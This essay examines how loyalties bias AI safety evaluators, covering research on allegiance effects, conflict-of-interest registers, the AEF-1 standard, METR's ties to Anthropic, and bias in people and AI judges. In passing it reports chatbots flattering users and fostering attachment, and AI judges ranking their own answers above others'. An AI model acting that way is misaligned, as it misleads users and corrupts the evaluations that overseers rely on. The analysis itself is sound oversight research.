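The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) pooled 75 papers on the funding of drug and medical device studies. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). The second ratio means that if half of the independent studies reached favourable conclusions, about two thirds of the sponsored ones would.

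Companies may mainly sponsor trials of products they have good reason to think will work, so the allegiance effect these ratios measure could include a good deal besides bias. Standard checks of trial quality did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did better on one of these checks, more often reporting satisfactory blinding. The figure most relevant to bias comes from only six papers. Conclusions in sponsored studies were less likely to agree with the study's own results (risk ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98). A better drug would improve both the results and the conclusions, so it can't easily explain a mismatch between them.

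Bond ratings provide a cleaner test of whether payment biases judgment. Rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay, once charged the investors who used the ratings, but in the 1970s they began to charge the bonds' issuers instead. Moody's switched before Standard & Poor's did, and *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the ratings that the two agencies gave the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's did. After Standard & Poor's switched in 1974, its ratings rose to match, but only for bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit. Because both agencies rated the same bonds, differences in bond quality can't explain the change, although something else about Standard & Poor's could have changed in the same years.

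Payment by issuers can also inflate ratings without biasing any analyst. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) describe how banks before the 2008 financial crisis took their securities to another agency if the first one refused a top rating. Suppose two honest agencies each have an even chance of awarding the top rating, independently of each other. A bank that can choose which rating to publish will get the top one three times in four. An AI developer that can choose among evaluators has the same opportunity.

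### Motivated reasoning

The usual explanation for allegiance bias is **motivated reasoning**, in which wanting a conclusion to be true affects how a person looks for and weighs evidence. People hold welcome evidence to a lower standard of proof and question unwelcome evidence until they find a flaw. They can do this while sincerely trying to be fair.

Suppose Ruth and Omar each sort the same 20 transcripts of an AI system's conduct. On a first reading, both put ten in a "deceptive" pile and ten in a "harmless" pile, with three mistakes in each. Ruth likes the developer, so she rereads only her deceptive pile, corrects the three mistakes and reports seven deceptive transcripts. Omar distrusts the developer, so he rereads only his harmless pile, corrects the three mistakes there and reports 13. Someone who reread everything would report ten. Omar's count is almost twice Ruth's, even though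 every correction they made was right.

Allegiance can influence data analysis at many points. Lilienfeld and Jones list decisions that researchers often make in good faith, such as which outlying results to exclude, how to fill in missing data and whether to report subgroups separately. An analyst who has a favourite may make several of these decisions in its favour without noticing a pattern.

People are poor judges of how much their loyalties have biased them. The agents in the company-valuation experiments admitted to some bias but badly underestimated it. When Moore and colleagues asked those in the first experiment how much their role had moved their private estimates, the answers implied a gap of about $1 million between the two sides, but the real gap was nearly $8 million. Murrie's forensic experts thought allegiance was a problem for other people. Those in public institutions suspected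 private practitioners, and experienced evaluators suspected beginners. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), Moore, Tetlock and colleagues use the term "moral seduction" to describe how professionals become compromised without realising it.

Some of the bias in these studies may have been deliberate. A forensic expert who hoped for more work had a reason to skew the scores knowingly, as does a rating agency. The private valuations are the best evidence that bias also affects what people sincerely believe, because those agents gave up money by being wrong. Penalties can deter an evaluator from skewing a verdict on purpose, but they will do much less to change the verdict of one who believes it.

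### Testing the analogy with AI

Nobody seems to have measured an allegiance effect among the people who evaluate AI systems for safety. In November 2026 Kalkar and colleagues called for research on how bias, conflicts of interest and organisational conditions affect AI evaluators' judgments. They work for organisations in the evaluation field, so they have a stake in how it develops. The research they propose would build on earlier work in auditing and the study of professional judgment. For now, the case that loyalties bias AI evaluators rests on an analogy with the fields above, and its strength depends on which features AI evaluation shares with them.

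**Ambiguous outcomes.** McAuliff and Arter found allegiance effects only where the evidence was not blatantly bad, and Moore's auditors judged cases with no clear answer. Many verdicts about AI are similarly ambiguous. Anthropic itself, for example, changed its mind about whether Claude Mythos 5 believed its instructions or brushed aside the evidence against them. Allegiance probably matters least when a system clearly fails, but most systems that come close to release will have less clear results, about which reasonable people can disagree.

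In Murrie's experiment, the effect was stronger on the PCL-R, which asks experts to judge traits such as superficial charm, than on the more structured Static-99R, where the difference was statistically significant in only one of four cases. Deciding whether a model's answer was "deceptive" is much more like scoring the PCL-R, because it leaves more to the reviewer's discretion. Counting how many hidden strings a model retrieved is closer to scoring the Static-99R, and may leave even less room for discretion.

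Strict scoring rules may not prevent allegiance bias. Blair, Marcus and Boccaccini (2008), in *Is There an Allegiance Effect for Assessment Instruments?*, studied risk instruments with fixed scoring rules. Scores correlated with later offending at 0.37 in studies by the instruments' own authors and at 0.28 in studies by independent researchers. The instruments' authors may have used them more skilfully. But Lilienfeld and Jones point out that if allegiance effects are no larger on instruments that need more judgment, the bias must enter during analysis and reporting, which scoring rules don't govern.

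An evaluator who learns late or never that a verdict was wrong has little chance to correct a bias. Suppose an evaluator puts the risk that a model will cause a catastrophe at 1 percent when it is really 5 percent. Most such models will do no harm at either level of risk. A run of harmless models would not look unlikely at the higher risk until it reached 59, when its probability (0.95⁵⁹) falls just below 0.05. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between a leading company's releases, so one company would need almost ten years to build up that record, even if every model carried the same risk.

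Narrower judgments can be checked against the facts sooner. Anthropic, for example, revised its account of the Mythos 5 incident within about two months. But eventual feedback doesn't guarantee good judgment. Rating agencies can see which bonds default, yet they gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages until the housing market fell.

**Repeated dealings.** Only a few companies build the most capable systems, so an evaluator that offends one of them could lose much of its work. The bond evidence and a field experiment with auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat both suggest that this kind of dependence matters. The laboratory evidence is more mixed. In Moore's experiment, only 17 percent of agents who hoped for more business endorsed their client's valuation without changes, compared with about half of the other agents. Of those who hoped for more business and suggested changes,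 two thirds urged a more extreme position in the client's favour. Their private estimates were not significantly more biased than those of other agents. The hope of repeat business may change what evaluators tell a client more than it changes what they believe.

Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of the leading AI companies and the evaluators those companies hire. They cite work by the Center for Democracy & Technology describing "cultural or social entanglement" between the two groups, with similar schools of thought about AI risk. These ties clearly exist in AI evaluation, but there is less evidence that they cause bias. In Moore's last experiment, agents who never met their clients gave somewhat less biased private estimates than agents who spent a few minutes getting to know them. The difference was not statistically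 significant (p = 0.11), though a short chat about hobbies is a weak test of how years of socializing affect judgment.

A small pool of evaluators could also make the bias it creates hard to detect. If nearly everyone qualified to judge a system shared the same view of its developer, there would be hardly anyone to compare them with, and the measured allegiance effect could be close to zero even if the bias were large.

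The experiments also leave out some loyalties that AI evaluators have. Researchers assigned people a client, but they did not assign anyone a long friendship or a settled conviction that AI is dangerous, which would be hard to do. Neal's survey suggests that convictions affect which work people accept, and the psychotherapy studies link them to results. The analogy is therefore strongest for evaluators hired by a developer or one of its opponents, and weaker for campaigners and for researchers who joined the field because of what they already believed.

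### Where AI evaluation differs

Much of AI evaluation is automated. A scoring program has no loyalty to the developer and gives the same score no matter who runs it. This keeps evaluators' loyalties out of the scoring, but people still choose the tests and which results go at the top of the report. When an AI model does the scoring, it may have preferences of its own.

Outsiders can also retest a released model, often within days, whereas repeating a therapy trial takes years. An evaluator who expects a critic to rerun the test has good reason to be careful. This protection is weakest where safety verdicts matter most, because outsiders usually can't test a model before its release, examine a version the developer uses only internally, or read its training records. Rerunning a test also checks only the measurement, not the interpretation.

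Unlike a therapy's inventor, some AI evaluators build their reputations by finding faults. This gives them a reason to avoid being won over by a developer, but it also gives them a stake in finding faults and could lead them to present an ordinary error as a sinister one. If some evaluators lean towards developers and others against them, their biases may partly cancel across many reports, but not for a reader who has only one.

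Finally, a forensic expert in an American court knows that the case has two sides and that one of them is paying. AI evaluators are usually told to be neutral and face no opposing expert. This less adversarial setting could make the effect smaller, and Germany's less adversarial legal system may be one reason why Otzipka and Volbert found so little effect there. But the lack of an opposing expert could also mean that nobody challenges a slanted report.

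Working for a developer probably pushes some evaluators' verdicts in its favour when the evidence is ambiguous, and working for the developer's opponents probably does the reverse. The size of the effect is unknown. Neither the 0.85 from the forensic experiment nor the 0.37 from the auditors is a usable estimate for AI, because the tasks, instruments and loyalties are too different.

### A study that would measure it

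A version of Murrie's experiment for AI would directly test whether loyalty biases evaluators' judgments. Researchers would give working evaluators the same file on an unnamed system, with transcripts, test scores and logs, and randomly tell each one that the developer, a group critical of the developer or a neutral body had commissioned the review. Comparing the other two groups with the neutral group would show whose judgments had shifted. Each evaluator would count incidents, rate the system's conduct and write a verdict, so the researchers could see at which step the groups began to diverge. If the researchers built a flaw into the system, they could also see which group was most likely to miss it.

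The researchers should record each evaluator's real ties and opinions before handing over the file. They could then test whether existing loyalties predict verdicts as well as those assigned in the experiment do. Recording ties beforehand would also avoid the main weakness of reprint analysis.

Recruiting enough evaluators would be difficult. A study needs roughly 15.7/*d*² people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a standardised difference *d* between two groups at the usual 5 percent significance threshold. That is about 22 per group for an effect of 0.85, 63 for 0.5 and 175 for 0.3. Three groups of 175 might be more professional evaluators than would agree to take part. Having each person review several systems for different clients would reduce the number needed but make the study's purpose easier to guess.

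The deception might work only once in such a small field. After the forensic study, Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that he and Murrie were "pretty sure they'll never believe us again".

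## Recording an evaluator's ties to developers, rivals and movements

Anyone who commissions an AI evaluation can list the evaluators' ties before the work starts, when nobody has a verdict to defend. Each tie gets a row in a register, showing who has it, with whom, when it began and ended, roughly what it is worth, and which way it might push the verdict. The evaluating organisation needs its own rows, since a nonprofit can depend on a developer even if none of its staff do. Managers who can change the report also need rows, even if they ran none of the tests.

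The register has to include questions that name each kind of tie. Psychotherapy investigators seldom disclosed an allegiance, but they weren't necessarily hiding anything. Someone who has spent ten years developing a therapy may not think to declare that.

### Which way each tie pushes

| Tie | What to record | Likely push |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Fees, grants and contracts, and their share of the evaluator's income | Towards what the payer wants |
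| Equity | Shares and options in the developer | Favourable |
| Past jobs | Employer, role, dates, and any work on the system itself | Usually favourable; unfavourable after a bitter exit |
| Prospective jobs | Applications, talks and offers, with dates | Towards the prospective employer |
| Free computing and model access | Value at list price, and what the evaluator uses it for | Favourable |
| Dependence on being invited back | When the agreement ends and who decides on renewal | Favourable |
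| Household and friendship | How close the relationship is, and the other person's role | Usually favourable; unfavourable after a quarrel, or if the evaluator fears looking soft |
| Donors' holdings | Large donors and their known stakes in AI companies | Favourable to companies the donors own; towards danger if they give because they fear AI |
| Stakes in rivals | Shares in a competitor, or a competitor's shares in the evaluator | Usually towards finding danger |
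| Commitment to a view of AI risk | Published forecasts, campaigns and public positions | Towards whatever the evaluator has already argued |

The last row is the easiest to leave out, because a belief leaves no financial record. An evaluator who has publicly predicted that models of this generation will deceive their users will look wrong if this one doesn't, and one who has called such fears science fiction will look wrong if it does. Organisations can have the same kind of stake. METR describes its mission as providing evidence about AI risks so that the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes, and warns that humanity could lose control of AI systems. If the danger turned out to be small, donors would have less reason to fund METR. This gives it a mild incentive to find danger, even if its view of the danger is correct.

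An evaluator's beliefs can also bias them in a developer's favour. Someone who thinks powerful AI is coming anyway, and that one company is more careful than the rest, may be reluctant to publish a finding that would slow that company down.

A financial tie to a developer's rival can give an evaluator a reason to be either harsher or milder. If an evaluator part-owned by company A reports that company B's model lies to its users, customers may move to A. But they may also conclude that all such models lie, in which case A would have preferred a milder report.

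A friendly tie and a hostile one, recorded in separate rows, don't necessarily cancel out, because they can affect different decisions in the evaluation. The same evaluator might go easy on the developer when deciding how hard to test the model, then write too severe a summary for fear of seeming captured by the developer, leaving two errors in the report.

Privacy is a reasonable objection to recording these ties, particularly friendships. The commissioner can keep the full register private and publish a version without names. A statement such as "Two of the five evaluators have a close friend on the team that trained the model" gives readers most of the information that matters.

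### AEF-1 and its critics

AEF-1 is the closest thing the field has to a common register. It is a standard and checklist for third-party evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations. The Forum published it on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce, itself an evaluator, founded and chairs the Forum, so evaluators wrote the standard for themselves. In an open letter of September 2026, the Forum points to early adoption by Transluce, METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio.

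Under section 2.2 of AEF-1, the system provider (the developer) must not have exercised organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Under section 2.4, the evaluator must have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", which includes disclosing equity stakes held by the developer's competitors. The evaluator then fills in a checklist, stating among other things whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors".

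The most detailed criticism comes from two blog posts by the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), posted in November, traces the money and staff moves linking the Forum's twelve member organisations to AI companies and to charities whose donors invest in those companies. People involved in the Forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), posted five days after the first, examines the loopholes in AEF-1. The Forum does not seem to have replied publicly in the two days since.

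His objection on employment is the strongest. The word "simultaneously" lets an evaluator answer "no" a week after leaving the developer, or while holding an offer from it. Scientific journals usually look back further. The journal PNAS, for example, counts interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. Bak-Coleman gives three cases:

- A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, and whom OpenAI credited on the system card for its GPT-4o model, later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.
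- A researcher left OpenAI for METR and worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't show the earlier job.
- One of METR's evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job during an assessment of Anthropic. METR's checklist still recorded "no" for simultaneous employment.

The third case is more complicated than the loophole suggests, because Bak-Coleman's evidence for the job talks is a disclosure that METR published with the assessment. METR gave a true answer to a badly worded checklist question, then volunteered information the question didn't cover. Someone who read only the checklist would not have learned about the job talks.

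On a plain reading, the general duty in section 2.4 already covers job talks and recent jobs, since both are potential conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman is therefore right about the checklist, but the criticism is weaker if it means that AEF-1 lets evaluators leave these ties undisclosed. Still, a general duty lets the conflicted person decide what counts, and the psychotherapy authors are an example of how that can go wrong. A question such as "In the past four years, has anyone on the team worked for, consulted for or discussed a job with the developer or a competitor?" would close most of the gap.

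Another objection is that section 2.2 rules out control by the developer under evaluation but does not mention control by its competitors. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, one of the four outside assessors that OpenAI took on in November 2026. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it, as Bak-Coleman acknowledges, but section 2.2 wouldn't prevent Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Mowshowitz, who criticises other aspects of OpenAI's programme, calls the four assessors good picks. American heart-disease guidelines have a rule that could suit such cases. A panel member with a tie to the maker of a competing product may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations it affects.

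As an example of family ties, Bak-Coleman imagines a founder who gives his shares to his sister, leaves the company and sets up an organisation to evaluate it. No specific question in the checklist would cover the shares. The general duty should, but that again depends on the founder seeing his sister's fortune as his own conflict. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, is more explicit. It lists a spouse who is an executive at a grantee, and a grant to a friend or romantic partner, as possible conflicts.

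The same invented founder takes money from a charity whose patron is also an investor in the company. Section 2.2 doesn't apply to the patron because he is not the developer, and no checklist question covers his holdings. This gap matters because much of the money for AI evaluation comes from people who made fortunes in technology. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some of these donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, and that former employees have sold their shares. He answers that the public would still distrust the structure, as it would if oil money paid for evaluations of oil companies. That is a good argument about legitimacy, but a register should still record whether the donor owns the shares, because this matters when estimating bias in a particular report.

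Bak-Coleman has a commitment of his own. He calls claims that AI is poised to destroy humanity "crank claims", and many of the evaluators he criticises take them seriously. Readers can check his interpretations of the clauses against the words he quotes, so his view of AI risk matters less for those interpretations than for his broader judgment that the evaluations are "clearly captured".

In its letter, the Forum partly concedes the point about AEF-1's limits. It offers the standard as one example of suitable terms and says far more work will be necessary.

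### METR and Anthropic

METR's relationship with Anthropic shows what a register might record. Anthropic has given a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR has published several reviews of the company's risk reports. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators in September 2026, he named METR as an example and compared the role to that of bank supervisors. By mid-September, critics were questioning his choice of METR.

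In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No". Much of the essay concerns METR's size and lack of legal authority, but its most serious objection is about ties. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff. Gyges credits METR with candour but thinks the disclosure understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as conflicted. A register would need to record how many staff have such ties, how close the ties are, and whether those staff work on Anthropic's reviews, which METR's disclosure doesn't include.

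METR has stricter funding rules than many evaluators. It relies mainly on donations and accepts no money from AI companies, including donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. By contrast, Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks the parties it works for to pay a market rate. Apollo also removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation.

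METR has long accepted free tokens. An earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, already mentioned computing credits from Anthropic, OpenAI and others. Gyges objects that tokens are the main thing these companies sell, so refusing cash while accepting tokens worth millions isn't independence. METR doesn't give their value on its public page. It needs some of the tokens to test Anthropic's model, much as an inspector needs access to a building. But it also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering, and without them it would have to buy tokens or do less of that work. Anthropic itself holds that evaluators should not depend on the company they assess, financially or operationally. Whether METR meets that condition depends on the list price of the tokens each company gives it as a share of its budget, which a register would contain.

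The donors are harder to assess. Gyges links METR to Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic and whose former chief executive now works there. Coefficient funded the organisation from which METR later split off. METR seems to have mostly cut that tie, but according to Gyges its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme that Coefficient had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone involved understood where the money would end up, but admits to having no proof.

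Even if the suspicion is wrong, METR may hope for more money from the same circle of donors. It is less clear what those donors would want to hear. They gain if Anthropic's value rises, but they also fund research on AI risk because they take the risk seriously, so a bland report would be of little use to them. The register should list the financial links without assuming which way they would bias METR's judgment.

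*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), a report for Axios, says that an Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR. It also says that METR had investigated an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, and that a lead outside investigator of the incident is married to someone who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that the appointment came after the investigation had ended. If so, the board seat itself was not a tie during the investigation. A register with dates would let readers check this, and it should include the date on which any discussion of a new post began.

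People who question METR's independence have also pointed to its links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many people in the movement consider AI catastrophe one of the most urgent problems. Such links could bias an evaluator's verdict about Anthropic in either direction, by making the evaluator quicker to see danger or more willing to trust a company whose staff share the same worries.

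METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest. Under the policy's test, which Bak-Coleman quotes, staff write down the full details of a potential conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The test is sensible, but METR's staff have to imagine the outsider. People underestimate their own bias, as the agents in the company-valuation experiments did, so the staff may well imagine an outsider who agrees with them. Gyges proposes that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, which would replace the imagined outsider with a real one at fairly low cost.

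In 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. An evaluator wholly under Anthropic's influence would be very unlikely to publish that finding. METR could still have a smaller bias, since a review can be critical and still be milder than the evidence warrants.

The main defence of arrangements like METR's is that the pool of evaluators is small. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that it has always been small, and that people from the leading companies are well suited to evaluating models. Strict exclusions would shrink the pool quickly. If 60 people could do a particular evaluation, 30 might have recently worked for a developer, 30 might have a close friend at the developer being evaluated, and 30 might rely on that developer's free tokens. Only seven or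 eight would have none of these ties, assuming the ties were unrelated. In reality the ties probably cluster, which would leave more people with none, though those people might be less experienced.

This argument is strongest for past jobs, because training a large model is one of the few ways to learn how such models go wrong. It is much weaker for a shared office or free tokens for general engineering. METR could give up either without losing any experts, though it would have to pay for the replacement. The large consultancies that might take METR's place would have other ties, since many do business with AI companies.

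### Ties that a contract keeps secret

A register can include only the ties that an evaluator's contracts allow it to disclose. The best-known case in AI is FrontierMath, a test of very difficult original mathematics problems. The research institute Epoch AI released it in November 2024. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems, whereas earlier models had solved around 2 percent. Epoch's paper did not mention OpenAI's support for the project until after this announcement.

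The omission caused a public dispute in January 2025. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said the contract had barred Epoch from revealing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions, with only a verbal agreement not to train on them. None of this shows that o3's score was wrong, but readers in December had judged it without knowing that OpenAI had paid for the test and seen much of it.

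Evaluators can have legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as the need to protect unreleased models. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sorts information, including funding and relationships with AI companies, into six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within the organisation. A relevant tie could therefore be confidential. Before signing, the commissioner can refuse any term that hides the existence of a tie, even if its details stay private. If an evaluator has already accepted such a term, the report can at least state that the term exists.

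### Why disclosure is not a remedy

Telling readers about a conflict of interest does not remove it and can make the advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked volunteers to estimate the value of coins in jars they could see only briefly and from a distance. Each volunteer had an adviser who could inspect the jars more closely. Some advisers earned more if the volunteer's estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high.

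Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 a jar on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20 when the volunteers didn't know about the incentive, and about $24 when the experimenters disclosed it. Disclosure made the volunteers more sceptical, and they estimated about $6 below the advice instead of about $3 below. But the advice had risen by about $4, so the volunteers' estimates were still slightly higher with disclosure than without it, and they earned less.

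*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) found support for two explanations of why an adviser may exaggerate after disclosing a conflict of interest. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may inflate it to compensate. The adviser may also feel that the listener has had fair warning, which makes exaggeration seem less wrong.

The first explanation probably applies weakly to AI evaluators. It requires deliberate exaggeration, whereas most allegiance bias seems to be sincere, and evaluators who exaggerate risk their reputations in a way that volunteers in a coin game don't. The second is more worrying, because an evaluator who has declared a friendship may feel the matter is settled and stop watching for its effects.

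Readers also have a harder task than the volunteers did. Someone who distrusts a figure of $24 can subtract a few dollars, but it is much less obvious how to adjust "risk is low" on learning that the evaluator uses free tokens and has friends at the company. Many readers may not adjust at all. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised trial at a medical journal and found that peer reviewers who saw authors' declared conflicts of interest gave papers almost the same ratings as reviewers who did not.

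Later experiments were more favorable to disclosure. In the 2011 paper, people discounted biased advice more adequately when they saw it alongside unbiased advice, which is a reason to commission a second evaluator with different ties. Sah (2019) found that disclosure could reduce bias when it reminded advisers of a professional duty to put clients first. AI evaluation has had much less time than medicine and accounting to establish such duties.

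The most useful result for a commissioner is in *Nothing to Declare* (2014), where Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Advisers who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid it, and their advice was less biased as a result. Advisers in the coin experiment had no such choice. So it matters a good deal when evaluators fill in a register. If they do it before the team is final, someone with shares can sell them, and someone in job talks can end the talks or step aside. If they do it the week before publication, they can only disclose the conflict.

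## Loyalty to the system itself: users, builders and AI judges

An evaluator with no connection to a developer can still be loyal to its product. Someone who has worked with the same AI model every day for a year may rely on it, enjoy its company or credit it with good intentions, and a register of interests that covers only money, jobs and friends would miss this. The evidence about people is limited and mostly comes from ordinary users. The evidence about AI judges is much better, because experimenters can repeatedly show the same answer to several judges or change the name attached to it.

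### People who use, build or love an AI system

Chatbots often tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared a flattering chatbot with a non-flattering one in two studies, one using hypothetical situations and the other live conversations. In both, participants rated the flattering chatbot's responses about 9 percent higher in quality and trusted the chatbot more, both to be competent and to be moral. Judging whether a system is honest is close to judging whether it is moral, and participants rated this one higher because it agreed with them.

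In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants talked to an ordinary assistant, an "objective" version or one of two flattering versions. They trusted the ordinary assistant more than the objective one (4.26 against 3.73 on average) and about as much as the flattering ones. Perhaps ordinary chatbots already flatter people enough that more flattery adds little trust. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) supports that explanation for one task, in which people tried to discover a hidden rule. An unmodified chatbot made people less likely to find the rule and more confident in their guesses, the same effect as a chatbot instructed to supply confirming evidence. If this holds more widely, any standard chatbot could win over an evaluator who uses it a lot, and evaluators may trust a system less than it deserves if its developer has made it blunter.

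Knowing about the flattery may not help much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed how people saw a flattering chatbot without changing its effect on them. Disclosing a conflict of interest also did little to help in the coin-jar experiment.

There is less evidence on emotional attachment. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven AI models respond to risky requests by or about children, including messages from users who have grown attached to a chatbot. One such user misses the way the chatbot wrote before an update. The benchmark's AI judges failed all seven replies, including one from Kimi K2 Thinking that assured the user "You haven't lost me". This shows that AI systems can encourage attachment, but not whether attached users trust a system more, since software wrote the messages and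 no real user rated anything. Attached users probably do trust it more, but one who feels betrayed by an update could also become a harsh critic.

People who build a system have a further reason to rate it highly. *The IKEA Effect* (Norton, Mochon and Ariely, 2012) found that people would pay almost as much for their own amateur origami as others would pay for an expert's, though others would pay very little for the amateur work. Affection can be hard to tell apart from skill, as with the people who designed the risk instruments that Blair and colleagues studied. An engineer who spent two years training a model has both, and so can give very useful evidence about it but is poorly placed to judge whether it is trustworthy.

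The best-known evidence on professional users comes from METR. In a trial it published in 2025, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. Afterwards they thought AI had cut their time by 20 percent. In fact, they took 19 percent longer when they could use it.

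That result is now out of date as a measure of AI tools. In February 2026, METR reported that programmers who returned for a second study took about 18 percent less time with AI, although the interval ran from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. New recruits took 4 percent less time. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many programmers had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. The original trial is still good evidence that experienced people can misjudge a tool they have just spent weeks using. Attachment may not be the cause, since economists and machine-learning researchers who took no part in the work had predicted even larger savings. The programmers may simply have shared a common expectation. The later study also shows another way that attachment can spoil an evaluation. People who like a system may refuse to work without it, which leaves researchers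 with nothing to compare.

None of these studies tested professional evaluators of AI safety. Most measured trust immediately after short conversations, often about the participant's own life, whereas an evaluator has weeks to decide, along with logs, test scores and colleagues who disagree. These advantages should reduce the effect when the question has a measurable answer, but they may help little when the evaluator has to decide whether an ambiguous transcript shows deceit or confusion. Evaluators also often use the systems they judge as everyday assistants, for far longer than any participant did. An easy precaution is to record in the register how much each evaluator uses the system and what for.

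### Separating self-preference from quality

An AI judge may rank its own answers first because it is biased toward them or because they are the best ones. The same difficulty arises with psychotherapy investigators, who may prefer a therapy because it works.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that the obvious measure of family bias, how much more often a judge favours its own family's answers than other families' answers, can be badly wrong. Models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judged pairs of answers written by those families, though no judge saw its own writing. Counting a tie as half, the Qwen judge favoured Qwen's answers in 62.0 percent of comparisons and the other families' answers in 46.0 percent, a gap of 16 points. The Yi judge's figures were 49.7 and 50.1 percent, so it looks fair by this measure.

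Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four families' and Yi's were the weakest. Judges from the other three families favoured Qwen's answers 54.4 percent of the time and Yi's only 42.1 percent. Qwen's own judge favoured Qwen's answers 62.0 percent of the time and Yi's own judge favoured Yi's 49.7 percent, so each favoured its family 7.6 points more often than the outside judges did. Across the four families, the rate at which a judge favoured its own family correlated at 0.95 with the quality of that family's answers, so it measured little else.

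The solution is to have different models judge the same answer. Measured this way, all four families showed some favouritism, from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. The effect remained when Awuni and colleagues accounted for which answer human readers had preferred. However, these models are fairly old and small, and they are poor judges in other ways. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, the judges picked a different winner 55 percent of the time.

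### The medical study

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent test of self-preference. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had asked an online service. The same eight models then judged the answers. For each question, every judge saw all eight answers without names and in random order, scored each answer from 0 to 5 on five criteria such as accuracy and completeness, and ranked them from best to worst.

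The main measure, **answer rank bias**, compares the rank that a judge gives its own answer with the average rank that the seven outside judges give the same answer:

answer rank bias = (average rank from outside judges) − (rank from own judge)

Suppose the outside judges rank an answer 3rd, 3rd, 4th, 4th, 4th, 5th and 5th, an average of 4, and the model that wrote it ranks it 2nd. The model's self-preference bias is 4 − 2 = +2 places. Writing well does not by itself raise a model's bias score, because the outside judges rank the same answer.

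In lists of eight answers, judges ranked their own an average of 1.22 places higher than the outside judges ranked the same answers (95 percent interval 1.18 to 1.26).

| Judge | Average rank of its answers, all judges | Answer rank bias | Competing answers it ranked below its own | Extra points it gave its own answers (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | +2.94 | 89.5% | +0.32 |
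| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | +2.22 | 93.7% | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | +1.24 | 73.7% | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | +0.97 | 99.4% | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | +0.73 | 30.2% | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | +0.68 | 56.8% | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | +0.65 | 59.8% | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | +0.32 | 18.8% | 0.00 |

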